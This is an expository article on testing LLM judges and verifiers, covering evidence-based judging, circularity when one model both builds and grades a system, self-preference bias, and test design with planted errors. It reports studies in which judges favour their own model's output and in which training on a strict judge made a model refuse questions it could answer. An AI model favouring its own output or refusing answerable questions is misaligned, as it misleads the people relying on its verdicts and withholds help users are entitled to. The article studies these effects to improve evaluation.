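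Some of the judges' mistakes suggest that a judge of plans must keep track of what each action achieved over the whole sequence, as well as know what a normal plan looks like. When a list of actions for setting a dinner table had the person place a plate and then pick up and place another, a judge marked the second plate for removal as a repetition. Judges also missed objects that the person picked up long before using them. Good planners presumably keep track of what each action achieved too, and in one experiment with teams of models, a verifier helped only when it could plan better than the planner.

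### Judging with the evidence supplied

A retriever that also serves as a verifier seems to have a large advantage, since it has already found the evidence. Giving a judge that evidence tests how much evidence alone helps.

Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models each answer questions from a provided passage and then judge their own answers using only that passage. Providing the passage removes a problem with many comparisons of answering and judging, in which a model may not know the facts. The models answered more accurately than they judged on three of four question sets. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

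This result is worse for the judges than it sounds, because a model that accepted all its own answers without reading them would judge exactly as accurately as it answers. These judges can still be somewhat useful, since accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong answers they catch.

Bandyopadhyay looked for the cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. When judging, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than when answering, and they made very little use of the answer under review. This would explain the invented Lyon case well, because a judge that barely uses the passage or the answer can't compare them closely and has to base its verdict on something else, perhaps on how plausible the answer sounds. But attention is only indirect evidence of how a model reaches its output, and two models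 are a small sample.

Training the models further to answer made them accept too many answers when judging, and training them to judge made them worse at answering. If that holds more widely, a model tuned for the executor's role could be a worse verifier than the model it started from.

These judges reviewed their own answers, so they could repeat a misreading they had made when answering. Two other studies are consistent with this. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that models were not reliably better at choosing among answers they had already produced than at producing an answer. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models attempt 86 competition maths problems eight times each. The eight attempts contained a correct answer far more often than the model could pick one out. Allowing eight attempts is a generous test of whether a model can produce a correct answer, but a system that generates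 many candidates and keeps one depends on being able to pick it out.

A model that gives a poor verdict may still have the information for a good one. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of small language models, and obtained accurate judgments on reasoning tasks from models that were weak at generating text. A small model's planning or answering score can therefore understate how useful it could be as a judge. Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

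The broadest test of judges with supplied evidence is ContextualJudgeBench, by Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?* It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each based on a passage, and the judge has to pick the better one by rules in a fixed order. A response should refuse to answer if, and only if, the passage lacks the information. Between two responses that do answer, the one that sticks to the passage wins. If both do, the more complete one wins, and if they are equally complete, the more concise one. A judge gets credit only for picking the right response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Of 20 models, o1 did best, with 55.3%. The table shows question-answering results for o1, DeepSeek-R1 and two models that their developers trained specifically as judges:

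| The judge had to prefer | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B | Skywork-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer over a needless refusal | 96.0% | 92.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| A justified refusal over an invented answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 32.4% | 11.2% |
| The answer that sticks to the passage | 84.4% | 72.0% | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| The more complete answer | 48.4% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| The more concise answer | 15.3% | 20.4% | 44.7% | 21.6% |

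The first two rows should be read together, because a judge that always preferred an answer to a refusal would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Skywork-70B came close to that. In the leave system, such a judge would be dangerous when the retriever fails to find the French supplement. The executor should then reply that the documents don't settle the question, but the judge would prefer a reply with an invented number. The scores below 25% for conciseness indicate another steady preference, for longer answers.

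The judges made some of the correct choices for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and decide whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. When only the verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, scores fell by about 20 points on average. GPT-4o can also misjudge, so the size of the drop is approximate. Telling the judges exactly which criterion to apply helped only a little. Neither a vote among three judges nor ten repeated verdicts from the same judge did much better than a single verdict from the best judge.

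MiniCheck-7B, a small model that only detects unsupported claims, beat the large models at choosing the more faithful of two summaries. It was right in 70.4% of pairs, against 59.2% for o1, but scored only 20.4% at recognising justified refusals. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do much better. The benchmark also compares pairs of answers, whereas a verifier has to judge a single answer. Scoring each kind of fault separately should still be useful for testing verifiers, because o1's average of 55.3% doesn't reveal the 96% and the 15% that went into it.

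Evidence does help a judge that would otherwise have none. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B confirmed a wrong answer about who voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it a well-documented fact. When given search results, it corrected itself. The paper also sorts the errors that remained after a search. In some cases the results were off topic or contained too little information, which a better retriever could fix. In others the results contained the evidence and the judge still returned the wrong verdict, as in the invented case from Lyon. A developer who sees only the final error rate can't tell whether to replace the retriever or the judge.

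### The direct test nobody seems to have run

The obvious experiment would test the same models as retriever, planner and judge on the same questions and documents, but there appears to be no published study of this kind. The closest on the judging side is *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), in which seven models reviewed the same answers with different evidence, including a damaged record of which clauses were still in force. Even when they could see both the old and current versions of a clause, the models caught between 0 and 34 of 42 faults for the right reason. The study did not score the models on retrieval or planning, so it is unknown whether good retrievers are any less likely to endorse a misleading record.

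The experiment would not be hard to design. Each model first searches for the passage that settles a question. Later, in a separate call, it judges a wrong answer to that question with the right passage supplied, whether or not it found the passage earlier. The quantity of interest is the difference between two false-accept rates:

$$D = P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{missed the passage}) - P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{found the passage})$$

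If skill at retrieval carries over to judging, $D$ should be clearly above zero. As with answering and judging, hard questions alone could produce a difference, so the comparison should be between models that found the passage and models that missed it for the same question. A similar test for planning would measure how often a model accepts answers that leave out a step its own plan contained.

### What another role's score can be used for

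Like answering scores, planning and retrieval scores can rule out weak candidates for judge. Llama 3.2 1B produced a plan rated acceptable or better for at most 1.5% of the contact-centre queries, which is low enough to reject it as a judge of such plans without a separate test. Similarly, a model that can't follow a French policy document when retrieving or answering is unlikely to be able to verify answers about one.

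A retrieval score also measures how often the verifier will have the evidence it needs, because the retriever supplies that evidence. If the retriever finds the decisive passage for 80% of questions, the verifier will lack it for the other 20% and may reject sound answers or accept unsound ones. A better judge can't make up for the missing passage unless it already knows the rule or can search for itself.

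The planner's and retriever's scores can't provide a false-accept rate or decide between two strong candidates, and neither can measures of other seemingly relevant abilities. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared how safely models behave with how well they judge the safety of responses. GPT-oss-20b was very safe but judged safety badly on one of the test sets, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the opposite pattern on another. Skill at following instructions had no significant correlation with judging on any of the tasks, even though a judge with a rulebook seems to need it. However, agent-oriented models have come out as the strongest judges of research agents, so experience with a kind of work may help a model judge it.

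A shortlist of possible judges based on other scores should therefore include more than the top scorers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models took the essay part of the Thai bar exam and also served as markers. The three best examinees, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 20, 20 and 16 out of 30, but as markers they agreed only weakly to moderately with the main group of judges. Minimax M2.5 and GLM-5 scored only 9 each in the exam but agreed with that group much more closely. This doesn't show that they marked more accurately, because the three best examinees may have been right where the group was wrong. But a developer who had shortlisted only those three could not have compared their marking with that of the other models.

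## Using one model both to build and to grade a system

A company that finds one model good at several roles may want to use it for all of them, including judging. The risk depends on how the judge is connected to what it grades. The leave system could have any of these connections:

- The judge grades its own output. One model writes the answer about Lyon and then, as verifier, decides whether to release it.
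- The judge grades a related model's output. The executor might be a smaller model from the same developer.
- The judge's verdicts helped to build the system. The company used them to rank passages, filter answers or train the executor, and now has the same judge score the result.

The main worry when a judge grades output from its own model or a related one is self-preference, a tendency to score that output higher than its quality warrants. Using a judge's verdicts to build the system it later grades raises the worry of circularity, because the score then partly measures how well the system satisfies the judge. This can happen even if the judge's model wrote none of the output.

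### How circularity inflates a score

In the earlier example, the verifier released 93 of 100 answers, 5 of them wrong. Suppose the company scores the released answers with the same model, prompt and passages. A consistent judge will accept all 93 again, so the system scores 100%, although only 94.6% are right. The judge's false-accept rate was 50% on the unfiltered answers, but it is 100% on the released answers, because the only wrong answers left are ones that the judge accepts. Even a careful test on unfiltered answers would not have revealed this increase.

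Researchers have studied circularity most in retrieval, where ranking passages by relevance and judging whether a passage is relevant are nearly the same task. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a "co-adaptation spiral":

1. Researchers find that a judge agrees well with people about the systems that exist at the time, and they begin to use it for evaluation.
2. Developers find that the judge also improves a system from within, for example by reordering its search results. Human assessors confirm the improvement.
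3. More developers do the same, so more systems share the judge's idea of relevance.
4. The judge scores these systems, partly by how closely they follow its own labels.
5. Developers adopt the systems at the top of the leaderboard, which may be worse for users than those below.

A passage that the judge wrongly labels relevant now ranks high, and the same mistake then raises the ranking's score. Dietz remarks that BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, would get a perfect score if its own top 20 results defined which documents were relevant.

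Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured the effect on the 60 best retrieval results submitted to a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems. They reordered each system's passages by the relevance labels of UMBRELA, an open-source judge. They then scored the systems by NDCG, once with human labels and once with UMBRELA's. By the human labels, the reordering improved the systems, so the judge was useful as a component. As an evaluator of the reordered systems, it did much worse:

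| | Original systems | Reordered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems that people and UMBRELA ranked differently | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau between the two rankings | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Kendall's tau is another measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties it equals

$$\tau = 1 - 2d$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs ranked differently. Among the top 20 reordered systems, tau was only 0.44, which corresponds to disagreement on 28% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones.

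This is an extreme case, because the same labels determined both the order and the score. Once every system's passages are sorted by UMBRELA's labels, the UMBRELA score measures only which passages a system found, not how well it ordered them. A system that used a somewhat different judge would presumably gain less.

### Rankers built from language models

Judges may also favour rankers that merely resemble them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this on 97 questions from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections, which come with human relevance labels. For each question, BM25 selected 100 passages and various rankers reordered them. Seven of the rankers used language models. Six "oracles" sorted the passages by the human labels, five of them with deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the top and bottom passages. Gemini models of several sizes were the judges.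 These are some of the NDCG scores on the 2019 questions:

| Ranker | By human labels | By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without mistakes | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with top and bottom passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven language-model rankers above the perfect oracle in both years. It ordered the six oracles fairly well, with a tau of 0.60 in 2019 and 0.87 in 2020. When the comparison included all the rankers, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14, which is close to random.

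The comparison with oracles probably overstates the bias, because it is also circular: the oracles use the same human labels that later score them. If an assessor mislabelled a passage, the oracle repeats the mistake and scores higher for it. A comparison without oracles is fairer. By the human labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash and FLAN-UL2 did not differ significantly as rankers, and FLAN-UL2 was slightly ahead in 2020. Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, scored Flash significantly higher than FLAN-UL2 in both years. This is what we would expect if the judge favours a related model, though it is only one pair of rankers.

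Balog and colleagues found no such preference for AI-written text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 question-passage pairs, spread evenly over four levels of relevance. If anything, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the rewritten passages slightly less relevant than the originals. Replacing the originals with the rewritten passages also did not significantly change the perfect oracle's score. The test covered only one rewriter and one judge, and style has less room to affect ratings of relevance than ratings of overall quality.

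### Preference for a model's own writing

Style matters more when a judge has to pick the better of two open-ended replies. Dietz and colleagues attribute self-preference to how language models work, saying that a judge tends to give higher scores to text it would have been likely to generate itself. This tendency is hard to measure because a strong model that keeps choosing its own replies may be right.

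Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality by comparing replies of equal quality. Their method had these steps:

1. Twenty models answer the same 100 questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supply none of the answers, each mark every answer out of 10.
3. Two answers to a question count as equally good if their average marks differ by at most 0.25.
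4. Each model chooses between its own answer and an equally good one by another model.
5. The researchers subtract a baseline, taken from comparisons that don't involve the model's own answers, from the share of choices in which it picked itself.

If a model chose its own answer 60% of the time and the baseline was 52%, its self-preference would be 8 percentage points. A model that chooses at random would appear unbiased, so the researchers first checked that each model recognised the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality.

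More capable models did not generally have less self-preference, and on some measures they had more, so a company can't assume that a stronger model will solve the problem. Having the judge compare the answers on several separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This needs only a new prompt, but about two thirds of the bias remains.

The weak point is how answers are matched by quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when marking the same answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. When people grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groups agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases. Random matching errors should largely cancel out. Matching errors would look like self-preference only if the two markers regularly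 undervalued something that a model does well and also recognises as a judge.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used the verdicts of other models as its standard of quality, found that both the style of the responses and the data used in a judge's later training affect self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model because some of that model's training text came from a model related to the judge. Most developers do not disclose their training sources, so a company may not know that its executor and its judge are related.

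### Answers that the judge can check against a source

Checking an answer against passages, as the leave system's verifier does, leaves less room for taste. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested self-preference in this setting. They had a model change one fact in every passage that mentioned it, such as a rise in basketball attendance from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, so many answers repeated the planted error. All three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told about the change. The table gives the percentage of answers with the planted error that each judge flagged, over 275 questions:

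| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

Comparing one judge's results across a row would mix self-preference with differences between the answers. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared the three judges on each single answer $a$:

$$\Delta_a = Y_{\text{same}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Y_{\text{other 1}} + Y_{\text{other 2}}\right)$$

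Here $Y$ is 1 if a judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and "same" is the model that wrote it. The average over all answers with the planted error was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7, so the models caught the planted errors in their own answers about as often as the other judges did. The average for Gemini's answers alone was +6.0, but Gemini flagged more errors than the other judges in every column, so this doesn't mean it was especially strict with its own answers.

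Judges flagged answers that had avoided the planted error 4.3 points less often when the answers came from their own model. Selvam and Ghosh argue that this doesn't indicate leniency, because such answers can contain other errors that the automatic labels didn't record. A human reviewer checked 25 flags classed as false alarms under those labels. None was clearly a false alarm, and 22 pointed to a real error.

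If most of those flags were justified, however, a judge that raises fewer flags on its own model's answers may be missing real errors there. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 unflagged answers, but that sample is too small to rule out a gap of four points.

The planted errors also came from the passages, not from the models' own mistakes. A model that misreads a policy when answering might well misread it again when judging. The experiment is some evidence that a judge won't be lenient about an error just because its own model repeated it, but it doesn't test whether the executor and the judge share misunderstandings.

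### What a model learns from a judge's verdicts

Developers can also train a model on a judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran this training 814 times on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

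A grader's information about individual answers carried over very little to new questions. Even graders that had the answers, including the official answer key, led to only about one additional corrected answer per hundred new questions. Doubts about a whole category of questions carried over much more strongly.

One set of 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama already answered correctly. A small Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers because it was set to accept only answers with a probability of being correct above about 0.98. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 for the Roman Republic. Llama had also known 187 former capitals that did not appear in training. After training, it refused to name 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

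To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance reused the judge's rejections from a more lenient setting and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Requiring a strict majority vote of five judges did not fix the problem, because the judges shared the same uncertainty. Models trained with that vote as the grader refused 85% and 95% of the questions.

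A developer could easily overlook the loss. Models trained with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random lost about as many known answers overall, but those losses were not concentrated in particular categories. The judge that caused the loss would even score it as an improvement, because its strict setting gives "Rome" 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

One alternative used the model itself as grader. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agreed, training rewarded that answer. This method scored only 0.2 points out of 100 lower than training with the answer key, and lost only about a tenth of the former capitals. Using one model in both roles can therefore work better than adding a separate judge, at least when grading means counting answers.

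Yue and Vance also list the predictions that failed, and some of these limit the practical advice:

- They expected the model's own vote to come within 2.5 points of the answer key for every combination of model and question set. It fell 3.4 points short for Qwen on one set, where many of the model's confident answers were wrong.
- They expected Llama to refuse at most 25% of the former capitals when a strict grader accepted all 12 training answers. It refused 31%, so the 12 verdicts don't explain the whole loss.
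- They expected more rejections among the 12 to mean a greater loss at every step. For Qwen, the loss was 81% with eight rejections and 76% with twelve.
- They expected the rejections in each category to predict which categories a model would give up, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. At a moderately lenient setting, it was only 0.14 for Llama.
- They expected judges to reject harmless answers to open-ended requests by category. The judges did not, so the researchers trained no model on that task.

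Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by category before training. At lenient settings, these counts predict refusals poorly because the correlation is weak, so developers also need to check refusals by category after training. It is unknown whether judges pass on their blind spots in the same way when the answers are long.

### When the same model may serve

Practitioners often worry less about using one model for both roles. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), an advice page for developers, says this is usually fine because judging is a different task and what matters is whether the verdicts match human labels. It recommends giving the judge a narrow yes-or-no question, then measuring the share of good outputs and the share of bad outputs it classifies correctly, using labelled cases held out from its development. It advises trying another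 model only if these shares are too low.

This is convincing for a verifier. If the labelled cases include the current executor's mistakes, the false-accept rate already includes the effect of any self-preference or shared misunderstanding. A company that finds the rate acceptable doesn't need to know how much of it comes from using one model twice.

The reply is weaker when the judge compares systems built on different models. Suppose that two systems each give 80 good answers out of 100, and that the judge rejects 5% of good answers from both. It accepts 30% of the bad answers from its own model but only 20% of those from the other:

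| Invented system | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the judge's model | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Built on another model | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The judge gives its own model a false two-point lead. A test of only one of the systems would not reveal this, so the company has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system.

The labels also go out of date when the company uses the verdicts to change the system. The verifier's 50% false-accept rate was correct for the executor's raw answers but didn't apply to the released ones. Even when the labels are current, a judge can agree with them well on average and still reject nearly every correct answer in one category, as happened with the former capitals.

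### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is a judge from another model family. Valence, a workplace coaching service that Dietz and colleagues describe, found that self-preference inflated its scores. It now uses separate models for writing and scoring, and calibrates the scores against human labels. Adding a provider takes work, as hamel.dev points out, and the unrelated model may simply be a worse judge. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, replacing GPT with Grok as judge of GPT's answers would have changed the share of planted errors caught from 78.1% to 77.8%, while Gemini would have raised it to 86.4%. The choice of outside judge made more difference than independence alone. (Whether it helps to mix providers inside a working team is a separate question.)

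Dietz and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, leaving out any related to the system under review. This multiplies the number of model calls, and the judges may make the same mistakes. On one question set, Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* notes that models from different families still share training text.

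A company can protect against circularity by holding back one judge, which it uses only for final scores and never to rank passages, filter answers or train the executor. This may lower the system's quality, since a good judge can improve a system when used as part of it, as UMBRELA did. The held-back judge also becomes less independent over time, because each time the company keeps the version with the higher score, it selects slightly for whatever that judge tends to score highly. Dietz objects that developers can build any safeguard of this kind into their systems as well. The objection is strongest for public leaderboards, where many competitors can study the judge, but a single company can keep its final judge away from the people who build the system.

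Human labels are the most reliable safeguard and the most expensive. Yang and colleagues paid \$77.81 for the automatic marking in their study and estimated that human annotation would have cost \$5,000 to \$7,500. Assessors should not see the judge's verdict first, because Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to go along with a model's label even when it was wrong. Old labels can end up in a model's training data, so they call for fresh labels on current systems in every evaluation cycle. For the leave system, people would need to check a sample of the answers the verifier has released, since the remaining wrong answers are the ones it failed to catch.

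## Building a test for the judge's role alone

The company can test a candidate verifier for the leave system on answers already known to be good or bad. It could build such a test in eight steps:

1. State the decision. The verifier releases an answer or returns it.
2. Fix what the judge sees: the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, in the form it will get in use.
3. List the faults that matter, such as a missing national supplement.
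4. Collect real faulty answers from the system.
5. Plant further errors in correct answers, and add matched controls, which are correct answers that differ from the faulty ones as little as possible.
6. Have people or a program label every answer as good or bad.
7. Hold some of the answers back until the judge's prompt is final.
8. Report the judge's errors separately for each type of fault.

### The decision

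Judging includes several jobs, and a model can be useful at one and harmful at another. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, compared three of them in a benchmark called JETTS. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters tried to improve the work of eight other models:

- Ranking finished answers: the other model writes ten answers and the judge picks one.
- Guiding a search: the other model writes ten versions of the first line of a solution. The judge keeps five, the model continues each in two ways, and this repeats until the solutions are complete.
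- Writing criticism: the judge comments on an answer and the model revises it, up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version.

For ranking and search, the score is

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the average quality of the answers the judge picks, and $p_{\text{best}}$ is the average quality a perfect picker would achieve. The default answer, with quality $p_{\text{default}}$, is the one the model writes when it always takes the most likely next word. If the default answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, the judge's pick on 64, and a perfect picker's on 80, then $h$ is 0.2. A negative score means the system would do better without the judge. The score for criticism is a ratio, and only a value above 1 would mean that revising beat both the default answer and the judge's pick from ten fresh answers.

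| Judge | Ranking | Search | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | not tested |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best reward model for the job | 0.113 | 0.195 | not tested |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | not tested |

The best judges at ranking were also the best at guiding a search, and Zhou and colleagues recommend the ranking test as a stand-in for the search test because it takes less compute. But a small reward model trained to score single steps, which outputs only a number, beat every judge at search. No judge's criticism helped when it was used to revise answers. Themis 8B seems to come closest, but this is measured by a ratio of each judge's revisions to its own ranking, which favours judges that rank poorly.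 The researchers read over 100 revisions and found judges that praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticised the style of correct ones. These judges are all from early 2025 or before, and newer models may write more useful criticism.

The leave verifier accepts or rejects single answers, which is different from all of these jobs. When the JETTS judges marked answers one at a time, they often gave top marks to a large share of the ten, so a judge that ranks well might still accept almost every answer. The company should therefore test the verifier's accept-or-reject verdicts. If the company also wants the verifier to tell the executor what is missing, it needs a second test that counts how often the revised answer is right.

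### What the judge sees

A judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much this matters, using agents that look up results and propose orders in a simulated hospital record system. She copied correct runs and put one clinical error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges reviewed the 416 faulty copies and the correct originals separately. Her main measure is paired discrimination:

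$$\Delta = P(\text{flags the faulty copy}) - P(\text{flags the correct original})$$

These are the results when the prompt told the judges to check each step:

| Judge sees | $\Delta$, final answer unchanged by the fault | $\Delta$, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
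| The same plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged about half of the faulty runs and about half of the correct ones, so their flags didn't distinguish the two. They couldn't detect even faults that changed the answer, presumably because they had no record to compare it with. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't improve discrimination overall, and it lowered discrimination on wrongly reported values by 0.18.

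This is a reason for the leave system to show the verifier the passages and perhaps omit the executor's explanation. The company can try both versions, but it should then choose one and test it. Any later change to the input requires a new test.

### The faults that matter

A developer who lists faults from imagination will probably leave some out. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared a working agent's automatic quality check with the findings of people who read whole transcripts. The agent takes orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer turns. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check had caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the check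 had not marked any of the conversations as failed.

Faults that need several turns were the hardest to catch:

| Fault | Needed to see it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic, or a reply in the wrong language | One turn | Sometimes |
| A wrong price or total | One turn and the cart data | Seldom |
| An item in the cart that the customer never ordered | Several turns | Seldom |
| An order placed without clear confirmation, or blocked despite one | Several turns | Very seldom |
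| "Confirm my order" after an interruption, when the agent has lost the order | The whole conversation | Almost never |

In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, remembers a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The agent's last reply can be polite, and the reviewer can see the danger only by comparing the allergy with the items already in the cart.

The title's "one in five" does not really measure what the judge model can detect, because the judge marked each conversation only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and half of the 30 recurring problems in the study fell outside all three. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 concerned the cart or order confirmation, and it marked 113 of those under brand voice. The notes had no effect, because the automatic check did not use the judge's marks and failed a conversation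 only when the agent gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often detects the defects and the system discards its findings, but this is less certain because they did not measure the judge's false alarms. When two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's notes, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge had written a note on 57% of its conversations, so unless the samples differ greatly, many of the notes were probably false alarms. The study also covers only one agent, and its generated conversations contain more of the multi-turn situations than ordinary traffic would.

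Even so, it gives the company good reasons to draw up its list of faults by reading transcripts, and to test the signal that actually releases an answer. The company should also check how much of the conversation the verifier must see to detect each fault. If an employee says at the start that she works in Lyon and asks three questions later how much leave she gets, a verifier that sees only the last question can't detect that the French supplement is missing.

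The list should record how much harm each fault does. Ghafouri assigned four levels of harm by rule, so that a dose ten times too high ranks above one ten times too low. No clinician reviewed the levels, but without them, an average would have hidden the fact that MedGemma, the only judge with medical training, was also the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

### Planting errors and adding controls

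Real faulty answers have the system's own style, difficulty and mix of faults. They should come from the company's own executor, because replies by different models can differ in ways that reveal which one is worse. On RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs replies by different models, Skywork-Critic 8B scored only 4 points below the 70B version. On the JETTS ranking task, where the judges had to choose among answers by the same model, the 8B version scored 0.039 and the 70B version 0.177. Zhou and colleagues suspect that style helped the smaller judge on RewardBench.

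Real faults are slow to collect. If 10% of answers are bad, people must read about 300 to find 30, and some dangerous faults may not appear at all. Planted errors can supply the missing cases, and the test's builders know the type and position of each one.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted errors in the work of research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a report with citations. Their benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of an original and a faulty version:

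| Where the fault is | Types of fault | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeating searches without progress, shallow reflection, leaving out evidence, inventing evidence | 140 |
| Tool use | Wrong tool, dropped condition, wrong search details, irrelevant results, citing the wrong source, stating facts found in no source | 132 |
| Final report | Gaps in coverage, drifting off topic, bad citations, claims without evidence, fabrication, poor expression, incoherence | 200 |

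They made each pair as follows:

1. They took a run by a strong agent and chose one step or passage to edit.
2. A language model and people checked that the intended fault was not already there.
3. A language model rewrote only that step or passage. It had to introduce the fault and keep the text fluent.
4. A program removed pairs with no real change or with broken formatting.
5. Two people independently checked that the edited version had the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their kappa was 0.86.

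The human check matters because models can fail at planting errors without warning. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes such a failure in his own study. One judge picked the correct answer in 64% of Turkish pairs but 96% of English ones. The gap persisted when he went from 50 to 500 items, and he found a plausible explanation in the judge's training data. When he then read 20 of the Turkish items, he found that a setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had cut off the planted wrong answers after a few words. About 12% of these answers were identical to the correct one. After he fixed the setting, the judge picked the correct answer every time.

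Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each way of producing errors before calculating anything. If a share $p$ of the items is broken, the number to read for a probability $C$ of seeing at least one broken item is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

For 99% certainty this gives 13 items if 30% are broken, and 44 if 10% are.

A program can also plant the errors, for example by changing the first number in an answer. The company can then check every item by automatically comparing the original and edited answers. Of the 50 edits in Ballı's test, 20 had silently failed, and this comparison found all of them. But such edits may be unnatural, and they cover only the faults that someone has written a rule for. A program would work well for planting wrong figures in answers about leave, but a model or a person would have to write a convincing misreading of a policy.

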